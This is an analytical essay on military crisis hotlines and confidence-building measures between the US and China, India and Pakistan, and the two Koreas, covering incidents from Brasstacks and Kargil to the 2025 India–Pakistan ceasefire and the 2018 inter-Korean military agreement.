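Freeman and McFarland take their title from an objection they attribute to China's leaders, that a hotline is a seatbelt for a speeding driver. In this view, the danger comes from American ships and aircraft near China, hotlines add to it by creating moral hazard, and rules for encounters at sea imply that American forces have a right to be there. A Chinese analyst told Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." Tan Kefei, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said in 2021 that Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while increasing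 its forces in the region.

The objection has some force. Chinese forces rarely operate near the United States, so the safety benefits go mostly to the Americans. In Breaking Defense's *Why a US Navy admiral says China won't pick up*, Rear Admiral Michael Studeman, a US Navy intelligence officer, says he believes Beijing sees the hotline as an American "safety net" and hopes the United States will be more careful without one.

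Green goes further and thinks China values American uncertainty for its own sake. "They want us to be anxious and nervous," he says. Some Chinese writing supports him. A 2020 textbook from China's Academy of Military Sciences describes crises as opportunities for the parties to "show their bottom line, find out their opponents' cards" and reach a compromise. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University gives a more defensive reason for secrecy, arguing that China values its ability to retaliate more than reassurance. Hu Bo of Peking University also points out that China, unlike the Soviet Union, is militarily weaker than the United States and so cannot be equally open.

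Victor Cha, a former White House official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, disagrees with Green. He doubts that China is unpredictable on purpose, and thinks its officers fear being blamed and taking bad news to their superiors. Freeman and McFarland add that junior Chinese officials who dealt directly with a foreign government could face accusations of foreign influence. Nobody will speak until the top leadership has decided on a position, which can take days.

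According to Crisis Group, Chinese officials may also regard opening a conversation as accepting responsibility for the incident, so if they see China as the victim, they wait for the other side to speak first. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) cites Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar, who says Beijing also fears that rivals would use crisis channels to spread disinformation. His account is plausible, because Chinese officials reportedly dismissed American intelligence about the Russian build-up before the invasion of Ukraine as an attempt to divide Beijing from Moscow.

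Finally, China may refuse contact as a punishment. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, has called cancelling or delaying military meetings "a low-cost but highly indicative policy tool". In 2018 China called off talks between the Chinese and American joint staffs after the United States sanctioned the Chinese military for buying Russian weapons.

The United States also withholds contact. Because of the balloon, it cancelled a visit to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, days before complaining that China would not talk. The two defence ministers had no contact from August 2020 to April 2022, partly because Washington wanted Austin to speak to General Xu Qiliang, a more senior officer than Wei, and Beijing took this as an insult.

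In 2021, Haenle found Chinese experts split over military talks. Some saw the talks as an unwelcome endorsement of American operations, or thought they hindered deterrence by reducing uncertainty. Others wanted more contact. Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at China's National Defense University, argued that high-level exchanges would "enhance trust and dispel doubts".

### What separates the explanations

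Several of these motives probably operate at once, but each would produce a different kind of silence. A slow chain of command should cause a delay of hours or days, followed by a conversation. The incidents of 2001 and 2009 fit this pattern well, as does the experience of David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon. He told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings, but when anything sensitive came up, they promised to consult their leaders and then nothing happened.

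Slowness can't explain silences that last for months or years. In July 2023 Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the Pacific, said that his request to speak to his Chinese counterparts had been open for more than two years. China's refusal of Austin's call about the balloon also looks deliberate. Chinese leaders could have proposed another date if they had merely needed more time. Instead they blamed the atmosphere, which suggests that they were punishing the United States. Still, nobody may have had authority to accept the call on the first day, since the ministry gave its reason only five days later.

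The seatbelt objection fits the balloon case less well. A Chinese aircraft had flown over the United States, so accepting the call would not have made American patrols near China any safer. Beijing may have felt that Washington was using the call to avoid the consequences of a provocation, but that is closer to a reason to punish Washington. The objection better explains why China resists clearer rules of behaviour and argues about the agenda of the maritime talks.

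Studeman says Beijing hopes that refusing to talk will restrain the United States. Crisis Group's figures allow a rough test of whether it does, because the two defence ministers were out of contact throughout 2021.

| American activity | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance flights in the South China Sea | Nearly 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Naval transits of the Taiwan Strait | 13 | 12 |
| Operations challenging Chinese claims in the South China Sea | 10 | 5 |

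Only the last of these clearly fell, and the change of American president in January 2021 may have contributed more to that fall than the silence did. The reconnaissance figures come from a Beijing think tank and the count of challenges comes from press reports, so neither is exact. Still, Beijing has little reason to conclude from these numbers that silence keeps American forces away.

The opposite claim, that working hotlines make Americans bolder, is not much better supported. Calls on the defence link and American operations both increased in the late 2010s. But a former Pentagon official gave Crisis Group a different reason for the operations, saying that staying away would mean "ceding to their claims".

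The evidence that China deliberately cultivates uncertainty is the hardest to assess, because outsiders can't tell a calculated silence from a confused one. In a 2020 simulation, American and Chinese experts had to respond after Chinese forces shot down an American aircraft. Only the Chinese team knew that it was an accident. The Americans took the lack of detail in the first call as a sign that the Chinese were hiding something. But the Chinese team had assumed that the Americans already knew the cause, and said it was an accident as soon as somebody asked. One exercise with no real stakes proves little about governments, but it shows how easily one side can mistake a misunderstanding for a deliberate tactic.

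The successful calls in 2020 count against Green's claim that the Chinese military "has never been interested in these channels". China took those calls because it was afraid and the Americans had something it wanted to hear. The calls are weaker evidence of how quickly China would respond, since the rumours had been growing for three months and the Chinese leadership had plenty of time to decide whether to listen.

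Japan's experience suggests the problem extends beyond the dispute over American patrols. Both agreements allow long response times, and Japanese officials also say Chinese officers lack the authority to answer. But Japan is an American ally whose aircraft patrol the same seas, so the comparison cannot rule out the seatbelt objection.

The command system probably explains the first hours of silence in most cases, while deliberate punishment is the more likely explanation for the refusals since 2022. Hu wrote in 2021 that putting the rules of behaviour into practice requires a "positive political atmosphere". The ministry's statement about the balloon applied much the same condition to the telephone link, and a crisis channel that depends on good relations will usually be unavailable in a crisis.

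Walker and Wehsener describe a deliberately unanswered call as an institutional failure, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* classes refusal to respond, along with coercion, as diplomatic misuse. The right label depends on the motive. The delays of 2001 and 2009 had more to do with design and command arrangements than with misuse. China's refusal during the balloon incident comes closer to misuse, because China seems to have used access to a safety channel to apply pressure. It may still have kept to the agreement, which, according to Crisis Group, requires each side to respond to a request for a call but not to accept the call.

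### Remedies that fit different causes

Freeman and McFarland take up the risk analyst Christian Ruhl's proposal for a text hotline that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm receipt while the leadership decided how to respond, and the link would be easier to protect in wartime than a voice line. The first link between Washington and Moscow also carried text, which gave leaders time to read and think.

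This would help with a slow command system, and a counterpart would not have to come to the telephone. Austin could have sent his explanation of the balloon shoot-down in writing, and Wei could have read it without appearing to forgive anyone. But a government can acknowledge a message without doing what it asks, as the Chinese ship did in 2016 when it confirmed the Americans' radio messages and kept the drone. A government that wants to punish its rival can also refuse to acknowledge anything. Text would also do little about the fear of disinformation, since a written message can mislead as easily as a spoken one.

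Crisis Group suggests halving the time limits on the defence link, to 24 hours' notice for a call and 12 hours for a response. Those limits would have been short enough for the 2020 scare, which developed slowly, but far too long for two aircraft flying 45 metres apart. Walker and Wehsener recommend regular practice and clear rules about who decides to communicate, who writes the message and who sends it. Practice alone would probably add little, because Chinese staff already answer test calls. Delegating authority would help more, but only China's leaders can do it, and they tightly control contacts with the United States.

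Freeman and McFarland prefer channels that neither government is tempted to suspend. They propose discreet official talks like those the two countries held from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, and a non-political American coordinator who would stay in post from one president to the next. They also want more unofficial meetings between retired officers and scholars. In 2020, such meetings alerted the Pentagon to Chinese fears before the official calls. Both authors used to work at the US Institute of Peace, which supported such exchanges and has since closed, so they have a stake in the argument. The 2020 case still supports them, although retired officers who pass on a worry cannot promise what their governments will do.

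The seatbelt objection calls for a different response, which is to link talks about safety to talks about the causes of crises. In late 2020 American officials believed they had agreed with China on a system for doing this. China could then raise its complaints about American deployments without using up the maritime meetings. Crisis Group favoured the idea but could not tell whether Beijing had accepted it. Linking the talks might make the meetings more productive. But China wants fewer American patrols and the United States regards them as lawful, so talks about causes could easily repeat the same disagreement.

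### The channels announced in November 2025

In early November 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met China's defense minister and announced that the two countries would set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate". Two months later Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual and said this one was unlikely to have any practical effect.

More happened in 2026 than this prediction suggests. The Chinese news site China.com (2026) reported that by early September the commander of China's Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, had held his first bilateral meeting with the American Pacific commander, in Canada. Aquilino had sought this kind of contact without success.

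Later that month, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China Military Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The governments also agreed on a separate channel for AI incidents. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says the emphasis on crisis management suggests an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

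Negotiations on the memorandum were slow. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesperson as saying that China "values strategic communication with the U.S. military". The Russian magazine *Profil* (2026), summarising a South China Morning Post report based on anonymous sources, attributed the slow progress to disagreements inside the American administration. If those sources are right, Beijing was not the main obstacle this time.

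The annual maritime talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two sides reviewed the 2014 rules and discussed topics for 2027, but it reports no new memorandum.

These meetings are better than the silence of 2023, but they do not yet contradict Freeman and McFarland. They argue that China often negotiates about crisis channels when it wants to repair relations, then declines to use them when relations break down. They would expect a year of cordial meetings during a period of repair. The terms of the memorandum will be more informative, especially whether it shortens response times and requires each side to acknowledge messages. If it does, either government will be able to check within hours whether the other is complying.

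## India and Pakistan from the Brasstacks exercise to the 2025 conflict

Officers normally answer the hotline between the Indian and Pakistani armies, unlike the Chinese lines. It connects the two directors general of military operations, who plan and run each army's campaigns. Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline* describes a call every Tuesday at 10 a.m. that continued even during the Kargil war of 1999. If either country had a public holiday that day, the two officers spoke on Wednesday. The governments have also exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992. Yet the Kargil war followed within months of a summit on confidence-building measures, and in May 2025 the two countries fought their most serious conflict since 1971.

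### The Brasstacks exercise

In the winter of 1986–87 the Indian army held Brasstacks, the largest exercise in South Asia since 1947, in the Rajasthan desert and Indian Punjab. India did not make its intentions clear, and Pakistani commanders feared an invasion. They moved their reserves towards the border, and India sent reinforcements. Newbill, in *English Media Commentary in India and Pakistan on Confidence-Building Measures, 1990–1997*, blames "cycles of misunderstanding and miscommunication" between the two militaries. Indian Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and Pakistani President Zia ul-Haq eventually defused the crisis through direct diplomacy.

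The operations chiefs could already talk over their hotline. "Miscommunication" could mean that Indian officers gave misleading answers, or that they told the truth and the Pakistanis did not believe them. Pakistan would have had little reason to trust even an honest assurance, because India could just as easily have given a false one. Pakistan needed details it could check, such as where the divisions would go and when they would leave, but no agreement obliged India to provide them.

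The first agreement after the crisis dealt with a different fear, that of attacks on nuclear facilities. In December 1988 Gandhi and Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, signed a pact not to attack each other's facilities. A historian quoted in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) traces the pact to information that India would attack Pakistani nuclear installations.

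India and Pakistan adopted rules on exercises only after another scare. Pakistan held its own large exercise, Zarb-e-Momin, in 1989. The next year an uprising in Indian-held Kashmir led both countries to move troops, and President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to urge restraint. On 28 May 1990 India proposed sharing information about exercises, preventing military aircraft from violating airspace and increasing contact between commanders. It also withdrew troops from one area near the border as a goodwill gesture.

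Pakistan replied that the proposals did not address the causes of the tension, chiefly Kashmir. Indian sceptics doubted that any such measure would stop Pakistan from supporting militants there. They also worried that the measures would affect the two countries unequally. Newbill cites the columnist Inder Malhotra, who objected that a proposed pullback would send India's armoured divisions about 600 miles from the border and Pakistan's only about 70.

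In April 1991 the two governments nevertheless signed agreements on exercises and airspace. They promised to give written notice of major exercises and not to point the main force in a large exercise near the border towards the other country. Combat aircraft were to stay at least 10 kilometres from the border. These rules addressed the dangers of Brasstacks much more directly than the nuclear pact had. Later crises began with infiltration or terrorist attacks instead of exercises. The 1991 agreements may deserve some credit for this, though both armies had also seen how badly an unexplained exercise could go.

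### From Lahore to Kargil

Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following February, India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled by bus to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. They signed a declaration promising to intensify efforts to resolve all disputes, including Kashmir, and to refrain from interfering in each other's internal affairs. In a separate memorandum, their senior diplomats agreed to give notice of ballistic missile tests, report nuclear accidents and consult on nuclear doctrine.

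Pakistani soldiers were by then already crossing the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Winter 1998–99 | Pakistani troops begin occupying heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, where Indian soldiers leave many posts empty in winter |
| 20–21 February 1999 | Vajpayee visits Lahore, and the two governments sign the declaration and memorandum |
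| Early May | India discovers the intruders |
| 26 May | India begins air strikes against them |
| 4 July | Sharif meets President Clinton in Washington and agrees to a withdrawal |
| 11 July | The operations chiefs meet at Attari, on the Indian side of the border, to arrange it |
| 26 July | India declares the fighting over |

General V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, later wrote that India deliberately kept the hotline open. In his account, which Sethi (2024) summarises in *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications*, the Pakistani side at first showed "feigned ignorance" of the intrusion, then spoke of "defusing the situation" once India was using air power. Vajpayee also called Sharif more than once on a separate line between the prime ministers.

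The hotline was more useful once Pakistan had decided to leave. The operations chiefs used it to coordinate the withdrawal, and also exchanged information about prisoners and the dead. According to Malik's book, the Indian officer produced captured Pakistani maps and soldiers' identity papers at the Attari meeting, and his counterpart cursed the fool who had marked unit boundaries on a map.

### Who broke the Lahore agreement?

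Many Indians saw Kargil as a betrayal by the government that had just welcomed their prime minister. Pakistani accounts contradict one another. During the fighting, Pakistan's government said that the men on the heights were Kashmiri militants. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief behind the operation, later defended it in his memoirs as a response to Indian threats. He also wrote that Sharif had received briefings even before the Lahore summit. Sharif has maintained that the army did not tell him about the operation. In 2024 he said publicly that Pakistan had violated the Lahore agreement and was at fault.

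If Sharif approved the operation before the summit, Pakistan misused the Lahore process by offering peace while it prepared an attack. If he did not, his army sabotaged an agreement he had signed in good faith. Sharif and Musharraf both had strong reasons to shift the blame, especially after Musharraf overthrew Sharif in October 1999. Both accounts may also be partly true, because officers could have briefed Sharif on greater activity in Kashmir without making clear that regular soldiers would cross the Line of Control.

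Sabotage seems more likely than a plan by the whole government to use the summit as cover. The operation depended on snow and empty posts, and India would have left many of them empty that winter even without the summit. India's official inquiry attributed the surprise mainly to intelligence failures. The friendly mood after Lahore may have made Indian officials slower to suspect an intrusion, but this is hard to show, and the troops had started moving before Vajpayee arrived.

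This distinction should not have reassured India much. An agreement with a civilian government is worth less if the army can start a war on its own, and a future Pakistani prime minister might be as sincere as Sharif and as unable to keep a promise. This problem was smaller after Musharraf's coup, because he led both the army and the government when the two countries returned to negotiations in 2004.

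The memorandum was largely unrelated to the danger at Kargil, since notice of missile tests cannot stop infantry from climbing a ridge. Most of the promised measures also did not exist yet, because experts were due to settle the technical details by mid-1999. The declaration's political promises were much more relevant, and the operation clearly violated their spirit.

There is a stronger case that the Pakistani army misused the hotline. An operations chief is among the people most likely to know about a large operation by his own army. Malik commanded the opposing army, but if his account is accurate, Pakistan used the hotline to mislead India, even though it was meant to prevent misunderstanding. He still thought the calls were worth continuing because they gave India insight into Pakistani thinking.

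The Stimson Center says that Kargil and a military standoff in 2001–02 prolonged the deadlock over nuclear measures. India and Pakistan still reached the agreements on missile tests and nuclear accidents that they had promised at Lahore, but not until 2005 and 2007.

### The BrahMos launch

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan announced the incursion the next day, and India publicly admitted the launch on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. After an inquiry, India dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. The political scientist Christopher Clary, quoted by the Stimson Center, calls this the first time one nuclear power had inadvertently launched a missile onto another's territory.

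As far as the public record shows, neither government used a hotline. Several agreements came close to covering the incident.

| Agreement | Main provision | Relevance to the BrahMos launch |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace (1991) | Combat aircraft stay 10 km from the border | None, because it covers aircraft |
| Hotline between foreign secretaries, the top career diplomats (2004) | A line for urgent contact to prevent misunderstandings | India could have used it to explain, and Pakistan to ask |
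| Missile tests (2005) | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | None, because this was neither a ballistic missile nor a planned test |
| Nuclear weapons accidents (2007) | Immediate notice of accidents that risk fallout or nuclear war | Probably none, because no nuclear weapon was involved |

The Stimson Center argues for extending the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles. It accepts that this could not have prevented the accident, but suggests that prior notice would have helped Pakistan prepare for a missile going off course. This would be true of a planned test, but India had no test to announce on 9 March, so a wider notification rule would not have given Pakistan any warning. The rule might even have made the missile look more alarming, because a launch without notice would have departed from the rules.

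A duty to immediately report the accidental launch of any type of missile would have addressed the problem better. Radar operators tracking the BrahMos would still have had only a few minutes, and India's call might have come after the missile landed. But the call could have reached Pakistan before its leaders decided how to respond, and a prompt admission would have been hard to mistake for an attacker's behaviour.

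The agreements had a gap, but the main problem was that India did not make that call on the existing hotline, which required no new agreement. Sethi describes use of the hotline by either side as "a common-sense action". The two armies had used it on 23 October 2011, when an Indian military helicopter strayed into Pakistani territory in bad weather. It is not clear why they did not do so in 2022. Indian officials may not have known at first what had happened, or may have been reluctant to admit an embarrassing mistake.

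Even when a telephone line exists, officials need a way to confirm who is speaking. Sethi notes that after the 2008 terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a hoax caller posing as a senior Indian leader reached Pakistan's leadership and could have made the crisis worse. A routine weekly call between officers who know each other is much harder to fake than an unexpected call between politicians.

### The January lists

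The 1988 nuclear pact is the most regularly observed of these agreements. It entered into force in January 1991, and the two governments have exchanged the coordinates of their nuclear installations every 1 January since 1992. The exchange on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the two countries fired missiles at each other, was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) describes the same simultaneous handover in the two capitals.

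The exchange of lists has lasted partly because it requires so little. Each government chooses what to declare, nobody verifies the declarations, and diplomats can hand over the lists without their leaders having to meet. The Stimson Center cites studies that found the lists incomplete, and specialists at the International Institute for Strategic Studies who call the agreement "now largely symbolic". Those specialists add that both sides' compliance every year, however bad relations were, still matters.

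The fighting in May 2025 tested the pact. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior military officer during the conflict, said that an Indian loitering munition had struck Pakistan's Kirana Hills, an area linked to the country's nuclear programme. According to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026), Chauhan said the munition, a type that circles an area until it finds a target, had been looking for radars near the city of Sargodha when it ran low on fuel and came down on the hills.

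If Chauhan is right, India did not break the pact, which prohibits actions "aimed at" damaging nuclear installations. The hills may not have been on Pakistan's list, but the governments do not publish the lists. The agreement can keep planners from choosing a listed site as a target, but it does not require them to keep a safe distance when using weapons that might go astray. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* argues that Chauhan's story, which he offered as an innocent explanation, reveals the danger of inadvertent nuclear escalation. A rule that kept loitering munitions a set distance from listed sites would reduce that danger, if the lists were complete enough.

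### The 2021 ceasefire

In February 2021 the operations chiefs agreed to observe a ceasefire along the Line of Control, where the two armies had been shelling each other regularly. They had reached similar understandings in 2003, 2013 and 2018. Sethi wrote in 2024 that the 2021 ceasefire was still holding and had lasted longer than the earlier ones.

The 2013 understanding shows how the channel usually works. The two prime ministers met in New York that September and decided that their operations chiefs should talk. The Pakistani officer then telephoned his Indian counterpart, Vinod Bhatia, and they met on 24 December at Wagah, on the Pakistani side of the border. Bhatia told Open Magazine that the meeting was cordial and "ensured a ceasefire". The two men also learned that each had family roots on the other's side of the border, and the Pakistani general later sent Bhatia sweets from Multan.

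Good relations between the officers did not keep that ceasefire going, and a change in personal relations is unlikely to explain why the 2021 ceasefire did better. Political leaders on both sides had to want quiet. The hotline let them order their troops to stop firing at the same time, and later complain about a particular shot without starting a new round of shelling. Local commanders also have hotlines, which they used in 2014 to arrange the return of an Indian border officer swept into Pakistan by a river.

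The understanding covered firing across the line, but it could not remove the danger that a terrorist attack elsewhere would lead India to retaliate. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed a Pakistan-based militant group, and the ceasefire soon broke down.

### The hotline in May 2025

India struck what it called terrorist bases in Pakistan on the night of 6–7 May, in Operation Sindoor. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, India's military operations chief, said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart immediately afterwards. According to Free Press Journal's *Did attempt to communicate in immediate wake of Operation Sindoor*, he was "brusquely turned down" and told that a severe response was inevitable.

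The message was therefore delivered, but it did not persuade Pakistan to hold back. India had just bombed its territory, and Pakistan had little reason to accept that the strikes were limited. Using a hotline to limit a conflict can also expose a government to criticism at home. The Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi later accused the government of having informed Pakistan of the attack, and the foreign ministry called the accusation an "utter misrepresentation of facts".

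Over the next three days the two countries attacked each other's military bases with missiles and drones. On 10 May the Pakistani operations chief, Major General Kashif Abdullah, contacted Ghai. They spoke at 15:35 Indian time and agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air from 17:00. Violations followed within hours. The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025) reports that India complained over the hotline the next day. According to Open Magazine, India used the message to threaten a "fierce and punitive" response to any repetition, and the violations then stopped. On 12 May the two officers talked again and agreed to consider reducing troops near the border. Dawn's *Pak-India DGMOs discuss ceasefire in 1st round of talks* (2025) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister confirmed the conversation.

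The American and Indian governments disagree about who ended the fighting. According to OPB (2025), President Trump announced that American mediation had secured the ceasefire, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that he and Vice President Vance had been in touch with leaders on both sides for two days. The Week's *Op Sindoor halted only after DGMO talks at Pak's request* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reports that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of parliament that only the operations chiefs had negotiated and that India had told Washington that Pakistan should speak to India directly.

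Indian officers do not fully agree about Pakistan's motives either. A year later, Ghai said that Pakistan had been "compelled to negotiate" and had "requested to stop", according to Punjab Kesari's *‘Pakistan requested to stop’* (2026). Chauhan said Pakistan made the request because it believed its strikes had achieved their purpose, according to Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026). He said India had planned further waves of strikes and wanted to meet its own objectives first.

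These accounts are easier to reconcile than the politicians suggest. American officials could have persuaded Pakistan to ask for a ceasefire, or India to accept one, and the operations chiefs could still have settled the terms between themselves. India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir, so it had reason to emphasise the direct call, while Trump had reason to emphasise his own part. The 15:35 call proves that the two sides made the agreement over the hotline, but not that having the hotline led them to agree.

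Without the hotline, Rubio could probably have passed a proposed time between the capitals, but he could not as easily have settled the wording between the officers who had to issue the orders, or dealt with violations the same night. The messages of 11 and 12 May are better evidence of the hotline's value than the famous call, because by then Washington had already announced its success and the remaining work was practical.

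The channel was less dependable that afternoon than its reputation suggests. India's foreign ministry said that Pakistan requested the call through its diplomats at 12:37 and had trouble connecting for technical reasons, and that the call then had to be set for a time when Ghai was available. Chauhan's remark that India kept Pakistan waiting implies that some of the delay was deliberate. Three hours is a long delay when two nuclear powers are firing missiles at each other. A backup line and a duty officer with authority to agree to a temporary halt would have helped with the technical fault, but not if one side had decided to keep fighting.

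### What still operates in 2026

The exchange of nuclear lists has most clearly survived. The ceasefire has also mostly held. On 18 July 2026, however, the Russian news site Vesti, citing the Indian channel NDTV, reported a firefight of about two hours in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control. NDTV called it the first major violation since May 2025, after several smaller ones. Its sources said that Indian soldiers had stopped "terrorists" from crossing. If so, this was another example of the infiltration that Indian sceptics said in 1990 no military measure would stop.

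The missile-test agreement has a more mixed record. The Stimson Center found in 2024 that both countries usually gave notice of tests, but faulted India for failing to announce a submarine-launched missile. The agreement covers "surface-to-surface" missiles launched from land or sea, which leaves room to argue about whether it covers underwater launches. The same study found that the foreign secretaries had never used their hotline in a crisis. The prime ministers' hotline has been little more useful. In 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir led to air strikes by both countries, Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, sent his request to talk through diplomats rather than use the hotline.

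Sethi distinguishes a hotline's technical and procedural strength from its political strength, and finds political strength the hardest to build. The operations chiefs' line has an advantage here because its purpose is routine, so neither government has to make a concession to let two officers talk. A call between prime ministers is a political event, and a leader may avoid it for that reason when relations are worst.

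Wider relations remain poor. Trade has stalled, and India's participation in the 1960 treaty dividing the waters of the Indus river system is still suspended. Singh (2026), in *What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor*, reports that unofficial talks had quietly reopened by June. These talks could prepare a rule on accidental launches or a wider missile-notification agreement, and the two governments could adopt either without first settling Kashmir. Neither measure would have prevented the attack at Pahalgam or India's decision to respond.

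## The 2018 military agreement between the two Koreas

The defence ministers of North and South Korea signed the Comprehensive Military Agreement on 19 September 2018, at a summit in Pyongyang between President Moon Jae-in and Kim Jong Un. It mainly banned flights, artillery fire and exercises near the border, whereas most of the agreements between India and Pakistan require the two armies to share information. South Korea suspended part of it in November 2023, North Korea renounced all of it a day later, and since 2025 a new government in Seoul has tried to revive it.

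### What the armies agreed to stop doing

The Korean War ended in 1953 with an armistice and no peace treaty. On land, the Military Demarcation Line separates the two armies and runs through the demilitarised zone (DMZ), a strip about 4 kilometres wide. At sea, the South enforces a boundary called the Northern Limit Line, which the North disputes. The American-led United Nations Command supervises the armistice.

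The 2018 agreement restricted military activity in wider zones around these lines. Within 5 kilometres of the demarcation line, neither army could hold artillery drills or field exercises by whole regiments. The agreement also banned artillery fire and naval manoeuvres in buffer zones off both coasts, the eastern one 80 kilometres long. Crews of coastal guns had to cover the barrels and close the ports the guns fire through. Each side also demolished 10 guard posts inside the DMZ, which was a small cut. *Both Koreas Ditch Their Border Accord* (Foster-Carter, 2024) counts 67 posts remaining in the South and 150 in the North.

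No-fly zones took effect on 1 November 2018. The distances run from the demarcation line and apply on both sides of it.

| Aircraft | Western section | Eastern section |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 20 km | 40 km |
| Drones | 10 km | 15 km |
| Helicopters | 10 km | 10 km |
| Balloons | 25 km | 25 km |

Either side could send emergency flights into the no-fly zone if it notified the other. The South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* reports that the South had by then sent in 180 helicopters to fight forest fires and carry patients, after notifying the North.

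38 North's *The Failure of the 9/19 Comprehensive Military Agreement* (2024) argues that much of the agreement duplicated existing arrangements, since the DMZ and the Northern Limit Line already kept the two forces apart. Its more serious complaint is that the agreement did not mention the United Nations Command or settle who had jurisdiction over violations. South Korean officers near the sea boundary already worked under the Command's rules of engagement, and were often unsure how to obey the new agreement without changing their combat readiness. These omissions were poor design and made later disputes over violations much harder to settle.

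### Who lost more by not flying

The no-fly distances were the same for both countries, but South Korea and the United States had far better reconnaissance aircraft and so gave up more surveillance. In 2019 the South's Joint Chiefs of Staff told parliament that before the agreement, drones belonging to the front-line army corps could identify 713 North Korean targets, including long-range artillery. From behind the no-fly zone they could identify 399, a fall of 44%. Yang uses these figures in *Gaps in Surveillance of North Korea if Military Agreement Is Restored* to argue against bringing the zone back.

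Much of the artillery can reach Seoul. South Korea's unification minister said in October 2023 that the North's long-range guns near the border could fire 16,000 shells an hour and that the agreement made it very difficult to detect such an attack in advance (The Korea Times, 2023). Many of the guns sit behind mountains or on islands, where a drone close to the border has a better view than one 15 kilometres back.

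North Korean Review's *The No-Fly Zone and Its Effects on Surveillance* (2019) argues that the critics misunderstand how the South watches the North. Satellites and high-altitude aircraft such as the American U-2 cover the whole peninsula, and other aircraft fly at medium altitude. According to the paper, the zone limited only low-flying drones, and the other sensors could make up for the loss.

The Joint Chiefs' figure describes what one type of drone could see, so it does not show how many of the 314 lost targets the alliance could still observe by other means. But the reply overlooks the difference between knowing where a gun is and watching it continuously, which is necessary for a few minutes' warning. Yang writes that even five South Korean military satellites, all working, would pass over the North only once every two hours. Daum's *What happens after no-fly zones are lifted?* (2023)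 reports that a defence official said in November 2023 that the restrictions had hampered the aircraft the South used as substitutes. The South probably kept most of its general picture of North Korean forces but lost much of its ability to see an artillery strike coming.

Drones that locate artillery to give warning can also locate it for attack, so the North had its own reason to want them further away. Shin Won-sik, who became the South's defence minister in October 2023, objected to the zone partly because it limited precision strikes. The maritime rules may have balanced the bargain somewhat. North Korea shelled the South's Yeonpyeong Island in 2010, and after the 2018 agreement it closed all the gun ports on two of its own islands, 5 and 7 kilometres from Yeonpyeong, according to Asia Economy's *6 Years After the 2018 Inter-Korean '9·19 Military Agreement'*. This arrangement fits fairly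 well with Schelling's advice to combine measures whose biases cancel out.

Within two weeks of the signing, Dalton (2018) identified a different problem in *A Challenge and an Opportunity in the Latest Inter-Korean Military Agreement*. The agreement grounded aircraft, which were the best means of checking whether the other side was obeying the ban on artillery exercises. The North would be worse off because it had no satellites to fall back on, and it might accuse the South of cheating simply because it could not check. Dalton suggested joint air patrols with shared cameras, which would have given both armies the same pictures. The two governments did not take up the idea.

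### From 17 violations to 4,050

South Korean officials and politicians have published very different totals for North Korea's violations. The Ministry of National Defense's *Defense White Paper 2022* lists 17. In October 2023 Shin gave parliament a total of nearly 3,600, which Asia Economy's *In the Comprehensive National Audit, "Over 110 Cases of Artillery Fire Violations"* breaks down. In July 2025 Sung Il-jong, a conservative who chaired parliament's defence committee, used ministry data to arrive at 4,050, according to Asia Economy's *North Korea Violated September 19 Agreement 4,050 Times*.

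| Count | Period from 2018 to | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | December 2022 | 17 | Artillery fire, one guard-post shooting, one missile, one drone incursion |
| Shin | October 2023 | Nearly 3,600 | About 110 artillery firings; about 3,400 cases of open gun ports or uncovered barrels |
| Sung | June 2024 | 4,050 | 4,030 cases of open gun ports; 20 others |
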